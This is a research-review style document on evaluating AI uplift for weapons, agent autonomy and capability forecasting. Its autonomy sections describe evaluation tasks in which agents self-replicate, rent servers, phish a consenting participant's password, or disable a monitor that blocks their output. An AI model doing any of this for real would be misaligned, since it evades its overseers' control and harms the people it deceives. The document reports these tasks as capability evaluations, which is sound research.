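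The 153 participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five harmless laboratory tasks. Three of these formed the core sequence, which stood in for a longer procedure in virus research. Staff gave safety training and stated the goal of each task, but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

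Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
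| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The difference in success at growing cells, one of the core tasks, was close to significant among all participants (P = 0.059) and significant among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. However, the researchers tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one result below the usual 5% threshold is weak evidence.

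### What the laboratory trial can and can't exclude

Because so few people achieved the main outcome, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They assumed that the tasks have something in common, so that results on one task inform the estimate for another, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

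Suppose 10 novices in 100 would complete such a task using only the internet. The central estimate means that about 14 would complete it with an AI model. The interval runs from about 7, which would mean that the models hinder novices, to about 26, more than double the number who succeed with the internet alone. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive, so "no significant difference" would mislead readers who take it to mean that the models did not help.

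Hong and colleagues conclude that the average benefit is probably modest and, based on the upper limit of their estimate, that effects above 2.6 times are unlikely. This reasonably describes the average novice using mid-2025 models, but for someone assessing a catastrophic risk, an increase from 10 successes to 26 would be serious. The analysis is also weaker evidence than the outcome the researchers had registered in advance, because they devised it after seeing how few people finished.

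The intervals are wide because few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but still expected far more successes than the nine that occurred. With so few successes, one or two people can reverse the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

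Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers calculated that, given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them would raise the completion rate to about 12.3%. The trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate to about 17%.

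A larger trial could have detected the smaller effect, but it would have been very expensive. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, more than five times as many as Active Site had, to have 90% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. Using easier tasks would cost less. If 55% of the internet group completes a task, as with growing cells, a trial of the original size would have about 67% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

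Researchers can also get more information from each participant by recording partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further. Many of the steps depend on one another, so the 21 results aren't separate pieces of evidence. But the results fit the positive estimate better than the idea that the models were useless.

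In some ways the participants had an easier job than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Other factors held them back. They could work only during the sessions, and 40% of those with AI models never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

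### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Some people thought the trial confirmed that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained only by doing the work. Others thought that mid-2025 models had not been good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

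Researchers from SecureBio and RAND looked closely at a core task that began with choosing which materials to use and how to combine them, which people could do entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis credited 56 of them with the right choice, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work.

Many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of the 29 who had a chance of succeeding, compared with 21% of the original 56. Many of the failures came before the practical work, at a stage where a good model should be able to help.

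If all 60 people had started with the right materials and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic because the 29 who made the right choices were probably also more capable in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done. Even among the 29, more than half failed, so practical skill was still an obstacle.

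Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers therefore expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. This evidence is indirect, since a novice may not follow better advice or carry it out correctly, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

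### Developers' own trials

Developers have also run trials, most of them very small. Zhang and colleagues describe trials by Anthropic in which novices worked on acquiring biological weapons with help from Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The models gave notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But Zhang and colleagues say earlier uplift studies typically had only 8 to 10 participants.

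Reflection AI published a slightly larger trial in November 2026. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous biological agent, and no one did any laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, with extra credit for getting further through the sequence of stages.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

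The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. Comparing two models shows which one helps more, but not how much either helps beyond what people could do with the internet alone. With only ten people per model, the trial also can't rule out that a substantial minority would succeed. One non-zero score in ten is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as 39%.

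The median score of zero that Reflection AI reports for both groups is not very reassuring either, because a catastrophe needs only one successful attacker. The person who scored 56 therefore matters more than the nine others who used the same model. That score could reflect unusual talent or luck, and a plan that an expert rates well may still fail in a laboratory. A larger trial with an internet-only group could show whether such high scores appear only when people have access to a model.

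### Why the trials disagree

| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Written research | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several from mid-2025 | Questions and programming | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Several from mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |
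| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 novices | Beam and Kimi K3 | A written plan | Average score of 0.4 against 6.6, no internet-only group |

The difference between the tasks is the most likely reason that participants showed a fourfold gain at the computer but an unclear result in the laboratory. Better AI cannot explain it, because both results came from largely the same models. A model can directly supply the one good answer a participant needs for a question, but laboratory work takes a long series of good answers, and the participant also has to recognise the bad ones and do the work by hand. The reanalysis showed that a wrong choice early on could make all the later work useless.

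Differences between participants probably matter too, though the evidence is weaker. Some people in the computer-based trial had experience testing models, while many in the laboratory trial had to learn how to ask the models for help. But in the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice might not have changed the result.

OpenAI's 2024 trial found a weak effect and the trial by Zhang and colleagues found a strong one, though both tested computer-based work. Better models could explain the difference, since mid-2025 models scored far higher on biology questions than GPT-4 did. But the trials also used different tasks and scoring, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

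### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

All of these trials concern biology. There is so little public evidence about other weapons that it supports hardly any conclusions. OpenAI gives its models a combined rating for biological and chemical risk, so readers cannot tell from a high rating how much of the concern is about chemical weapons.

Reflection AI's chemical assessment includes just one published test of what models know about the subject. It has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and leaves out information its designers thought too sensitive to publish. The open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. Random guessing would score 25%. Reflection AI cautions that such scores do not show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. They are also weak evidence of uplift, because a search engine might supply many of the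 same answers.

Reflection AI publishes no results for radiological and nuclear weapons, since its framework has no category for them. Evidence is generally scarce, probably partly because governments classify much of what they know about nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for a company to write realistic questions or publish the answers. Developers may also consider the risk lower because the materials are rare and closely guarded. That would be a reasonable argument about the threat, but it would not show how much a model can help someone who already has the materials.

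The biological results can't fill this gap because they depend on how much of the work takes knowledge rather than practical skill, and on where novices get stuck. Both may be quite different for another weapon.

### Trials are slower than models

Newer models became available while Hong and colleagues' 39-day trial was still running. GPT-5 came out on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and the researchers let participants use both. This kept the trial close to real conditions, but the result is an average over a changing set of tools. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The reanalysis of the conversations followed in November, more than 14 months after that session, when GPT-6.2 Astra was about to be released.

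A developer may allow only a few weeks for outside testing before a release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, 22 days before OpenAI released the model on November 17. It reported its first findings after four days and delivered its final report on November 13. An eight-week trial would not have fit in that time, even without recruitment or analysis.

The quick tests were still useful. With its external filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests on a multi-step biology task with obvious potential for misuse, although earlier models had refused them all. Before the release, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. But in a few days of testing, it is much easier to find a fault in refusals than to detect an effect on what novices can achieve.

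Researchers could keep an old trial useful for longer by asking new models the participants' recorded questions, much as Rodriguez and colleagues checked whether 2026 models repeat old mistakes. This takes far less time than recruiting new participants. It works best for decisions made at a computer, where experts can check the advice, and worst for practical work, where a better answer might have changed what the participant asked next.

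Researchers could also run laboratory trials continuously, with new participants joining each month and using whatever models are then available. The internet-only group would provide a steady baseline for measuring whether the advantage from AI was growing. This would be costly, and each month's group would be too small to support firm conclusions on its own. Developers could share the cost, as they already do to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the 2025 trial.

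Until such trials exist, a developer that wants laboratory evidence in time for a release has to use results from an earlier model and adjust for improvements since then. The 2025 trial is a poor starting point because, even before that adjustment, its interval runs from slight harm to a more than twofold benefit. Reflection AI reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

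## What have tests of autonomy found?

In most trials of weapons assistance, a person did the work and a model gave advice. An autonomous agent could also do the computer work itself and keep trying when attempts fail. This would help attackers who can't afford to hire programmers or who would give up after a week of failures. Autonomy also makes other dangerous abilities easier to use. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is a greater threat if it can search thousands of systems without anyone directing each step. In a weapons project, an agent could take over much of the planning and analysis, but people would still have to do the laboratory work.

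Researchers have tested autonomy mainly by checking whether a model could keep itself running and spread without human help, and by measuring how long a task it can complete.

### Could a model survive on its own?

METR, then called ARC Evals, ran an early set of tests in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a single system's ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

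The definition does not require a model to escape from its developer, because METR wanted to know how dangerous a model would be if somebody leaked or stole its weights. A thief could hand over the weights and train the model further. A system with all four abilities might then run thousands or millions of copies for years. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail and ransomware could do serious damage.

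The tests consisted of 12 tasks. In the easiest, the agent had to find a password in a computer's files. Others involved setting up a Bitcoin wallet, renting a server and installing an open-source model on it, and writing a program that restarts the agent whenever its computer restarts. In one of the hardest, the agent had to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the testers intercepted the emails and wrote the replies.

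The researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and ran each once on every task. A human overseer watched the runs, replaced refusals with a sentence agreeing to continue, and graded each result as complete, partially complete or not complete. For example, on a task that called for the ten most-read BBC articles, any correct headline from the BBC's home page counted as partial completion.

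The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name and based its message on what it found.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately made the tasks easier than real replication, so they could conclude that these agents were far from capable of it. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, trained with perhaps 100 times the effective compute, unless developers tested those models during training. They thought that further training of existing models could also produce much more capable agents. With only one run per task, the study could not measure how often an agent would succeed.

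### Scoring progress by milestones

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for a similar ability, which it called self-proliferation. *Dangerous Capability Evals* describes tasks such as building a product that people would pay for, or raising donations by editing a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for them. A related test measured whether an agent understood its own situation. The agent had to write an email containing a swear word, but a monitor blocked such words, so it could succeed only by noticing and disabling the monitor.

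Google DeepMind split its tasks into milestones to measure partial progress. In a hypothetical replication task with four milestones, testers would start the agent at each one with the earlier work already done.

| Milestone | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Open the necessary accounts | 50% | 70% |
| Rent a server | 40% | 60% |
| Install the model on it | 20% | 50% |
| Keep the copy running | 5% | 40% |
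| Whole task (product of the four) | 0.2% | 8.4% |

Testers would need an average of about 500 full attempts to see the older model succeed once. With milestones, a few dozen attempts at each stage give a usable estimate and show which obstacle is holding the model back.

The estimate can be too high, because an agent that reaches the third milestone by itself may have made mistakes on the way, such as losing a password, that a clean start removes. It can also be too low, because an agent may find a route that avoids a milestone.

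According to *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 20% higher on most of Google DeepMind's tests than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was only two or three months older. A few weeks of work on elicitation then added roughly another 30%, so better testing raised scores more than the newer model did.

### From components to the whole

In 2025 the UK's AISI published RepliBench, a larger set of component tasks for self-replication. Models' success rate on such tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautioned that the tests do not reproduce real-world conditions, where a model might face identity checks and people trying to shut it down.

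An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on each component can still have a low overall success rate, about 13% if replication requires four independent components. But the increase weakens the argument that worked in 2023, that agents couldn't replicate because they failed even the simplified tasks. If a model passes most of the component tests, its developer has to test the whole process or show that real-world obstacles would stop the model.

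*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claims that existing systems have already copied themselves. The paper treats self-replication as an essential step towards a fleet of agents outside human control, and notes that METR's 2023 tasks tested only parts of the process. But copying is only one part of METR's definition. A system might be able to copy itself on a computer it already controls but be unable to earn money or rent another computer.

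### How METR measures a time horizon

Replication tests cover one route to harm. METR's other measure, the time horizon, tracks general progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. The shortest take a person a few seconds. The longest in the original set were research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

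METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead.

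Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task and checks whether it earned any of its scores by cheating. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is exactly 50%. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and an invented β of 0.6, the curve gives these values:

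| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same agent has an 80% time horizon of only 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

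That pattern matters for misuse because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, five attempts per task would complete 97% of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the third of tasks with mixed results, five attempts would complete only about 66%.

### The trend and its ceiling

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the main points on METR's chart:

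| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

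The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where an agent's success rate falls to half, testers need tasks on which it usually fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January, but only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. One extra success on those five tasks raises the agent's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. On a curve with a β of 0.6, raising the success rate at a given task length from 40% to 60% makes the horizon about two and a half times as long.

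In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a value of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave three incompatible results. METR could tell that the newest models were better than their predecessors, but it could no longer measure how much better.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and that growth was still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks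 that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures are second-hand but plausible. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, although the tasks changed in the meantime.

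A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold growth a year, so METR's data don't yet show that slowdown.

### How solid is the trend?

The trend depends on METR's figures for how long tasks take people, which are open to dispute. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group. METR thinks its figures are probably too long, because contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. But counting only successful attempts shortens the figures, because the slowest people may never finish.

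If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would distort the doubling time as well.

The trend also held when METR changed the tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its figures for 14 models on its larger set of tasks, and the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

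However, doubling a task's length does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

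This finding matters mainly for older models. Part of the jump from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 may have occurred because doublings are easier in that range. Growth since then has been above 30 minutes, where each doubling seems to represent a more consistent increase in difficulty.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Witkin, drawing on METR's own account, lists ways real work differs. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake.

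Measurements of real work give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents had not quite reached a 50% success rate on those of these tasks that take two to four hours. METR's new tests suggest that the best models reach that rate on tasks that take about a week. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

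In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that real-world ability is also growing much more slowly than METR's chart implies, at least at 80% reliability. OpenAI's figures suggest how this could happen while success rates rise quickly. Fitting METR's kind of curve to them, with three and six hours as the midpoints, puts the 50% horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, because the curve becomes flatter. Two points are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the measured range, so these results are illustrative and not reliable enough for planning.

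Tests of judgement have had similar results. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models at the research organisation Epoch AI on the organisation's own tasks, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

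METR's chart is probably a better guide to autonomous cyberattacks than to biological weapons, because hacking has clear goals and quick feedback, which makes it more similar to METR's tests than laboratory work is. But a mistake on a live network can alert the defenders, and few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes in a similar way.

### How reliable does an attacker need an agent to be?

*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless", because an agent that has to complete three such tasks in a row will usually fail. Its chance of completing all three is 12.5% (0.5³), compared with 51% if it succeeds at each task 80% of the time.

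Unreliability is a good reason for a company not to trust an agent with important work, but an attacker may need much less reliability. A criminal who sends an agent against 100 organisations and breaks into 12 has done very well. Failure matters little if the agent can move on to another target, but much more if there is only one target and a failed attempt reveals the attack.

An early-warning evaluation should therefore use the success rate that matters in the threat model. For attacks that are easy to repeat, even the 50% horizon may be too demanding, and testers should look at the length of task that an agent completes once in 20 attempts. For an attack with only one chance, they would want a rate of 90% or more. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

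### How many hours are dangerous?

Testers can follow the trend in time horizon for years, which they can't do with most tests of dangerous abilities. But the time horizon doesn't identify a level at which catastrophe becomes possible, and a horizon of 40 hours can't be linked to harm until a developer adds a threat model. Google's 2024 autonomy threshold did describe such a level: a model able to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

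The threat model has to include how long the longest indivisible piece of the attack would take a skilled person. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could work on them at the same time. An attacker could divide the work in the same way. A fraud campaign with a million victims might need only an agent that can handle one conversation, so a short time horizon would offer no protection against it. Breaking into a well-defended network, by contrast, could require weeks of connected work.

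METR also found similar exponential growth in horizons outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A developer concerned about biology therefore can't assume that a horizon measured on software tasks applies.

A better use for the time horizon is to decide when to run more specific tests. If the longest piece of an attack would take an expert 20 hours, the length of AISI's hacking simulation The Last Ones, a developer could schedule that simulation once its models reach a horizon of about five hours. The developer would have to measure the horizon itself, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, publishes results only for public models and does not promise to cover every release.

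## Can the dangerous abilities of the next model be forecast?

Tests measure existing models, but how long a developer has to prepare depends on the models that come next. For example, a developer whose best model has a five-hour time horizon has to estimate whether the next one will reach 10 hours or 40. OpenAI relied on such an estimate in June 2025, when it announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology.

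Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores, predict performance on difficult tasks from broader measures of ability, or ask experts. Researchers can compare past forecasts from all three methods with later results.

### Extending a trend

AISI's hacking tests show how a trend forecast can go wrong. They measure a model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

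In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same figure. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

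Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one takes 4.9 doublings. From the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, that would take until the end of 2028 at the eight-month rate and until August 2027 at the 4.7-month rate. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because six tasks are too few to fix a horizon and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on AISI's trend line, but both forecasts were probably more than a year too late.

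To check whether its February estimate depended on any one model, AISI left out each model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range shows that the curve described past models well, but not that it can predict new ones. AISI cautions that the curve is not a prediction.

Such a revision can leave a developer with much less time. A safety buffer of two doublings lasts 16 months at the older rate and just over nine at the newer one. Both revisions were toward faster progress, so a developer would be wise to plan for progress faster than its fitted curve.

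Forecasts based on release dates can also miss improvements between releases. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model, and this was the version that completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

### Predicting hard tasks from general ability

Trend forecasts need a series of past scores, which a new test doesn't have. Forecasters can do without those scores if a model's performance on a hard task depends on general abilities that existing tests already measure.

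Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this idea on 77 public models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. They found that scores on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming rise and fall together. One weighted average of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages explained about 97%.

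They then related these averages, S₁ to S₃, to the success rate on a harder task:

success rate = σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve METR fits to its results. The researchers estimate a and the three b values from models that have already taken the harder test. Within a family, each average rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation, so computation alone is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers.

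Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, using only models that scored much lower. They published their formulas in May 2024 and compared the predictions with the results of 20 newer models that September. The predictions remained accurate on tasks such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, and had much smaller errors than predictions based on training computation.

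This is good evidence for the method, but the advance check covered only four months. The method also needs some models that score above chance on the hard task, because if every model scores zero, a forecaster can't estimate where the curve begins to rise. It also requires running the common tests on the new model first, so the forecast comes too late to help decide whether to train that model.

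Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by forecasting general ability too. They compared six methods of predicting a test score from either a model's release date or its training computation. Some predicted the score directly. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either a weighted average of test scores or an Elo rating, which rises when users of the website Chatbot Arena prefer a model's answers to a rival's.

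The researchers fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the results of newer ones, with 38 models in all. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time. This measure gives large misses extra weight.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through the average of test scores | Through the Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
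| Training computation | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then used those ratings to forecast agents' performance. They chose Elo because almost every leading model has a public rating. They made forecasts for agents with simple tools and, where data existed, for agents with the best publicly known tools and methods.

| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple tools | Forecast for January 2026, best tools | Date of strong performance (95% interval) |
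|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Strong performance means 90% with the best tools on the first two tests, and a score of 1, the level of human experts, on the third.

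The researchers expected agents with simple tools to rise from 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028. On an S-shaped curve through those two scores, an error of 9.5 points near the middle amounts to about four and a half months. That would use up all the lead time in the worked timetable with a four-month doubling time.

Elicitation can make an even bigger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. The forecast date for reaching 90% differs by 22 months depending on which tools the forecaster assumes. Forecasting what attackers could do therefore requires forecasting the tools they will have.

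The backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, because some of its periods were only two months long. Most of the models also came from a time when progress depended mainly on larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues warned that models trained to reason for longer before answering might improve faster than forecast.

A developer can forecast over a shorter period by measuring a model during training. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking how well the model predicts the next piece of a scientific or technical text, a measure called perplexity. Perplexity changes gradually and gives usable readings before the model can answer test questions. But it would not reveal a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, which the forum says may need its own assessment.

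### Do abilities appear suddenly?

These methods assume that ability grows fairly smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases that seemed to contradict this. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale, then rises well above that level.

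A well-known example is three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 1%, 8% and 80%. A forecaster who had seen only the first two results would have predicted 32% for the largest model using a straight line against the logarithm of model size, or 99% using an S-shaped curve. Both curves fit the two smaller models perfectly, but both predictions are far from the true result.

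Flat scores can also lead experts to the wrong explanation. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying another. But Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

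Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer with four correct digits out of five gets the same score as nonsense. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of a perfect five-digit answer is p⁵, which stays low at first as p increases and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth.

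Larger tests can reveal early progress that smaller ones miss, so a model that scores zero on a short test may still have some ability. For example, a model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly will score zero on a 100-question test 61% of the time (0.995^100), but on a 1,000-question test less than 1% of the time.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the effect of scoring. On six tasks, they found that models gave the correct answer a steadily higher probability even while their scores stayed flat. But they argued that no one could use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. They also found jumps in scores on multiple-choice tests, where answers cannot earn partial credit.

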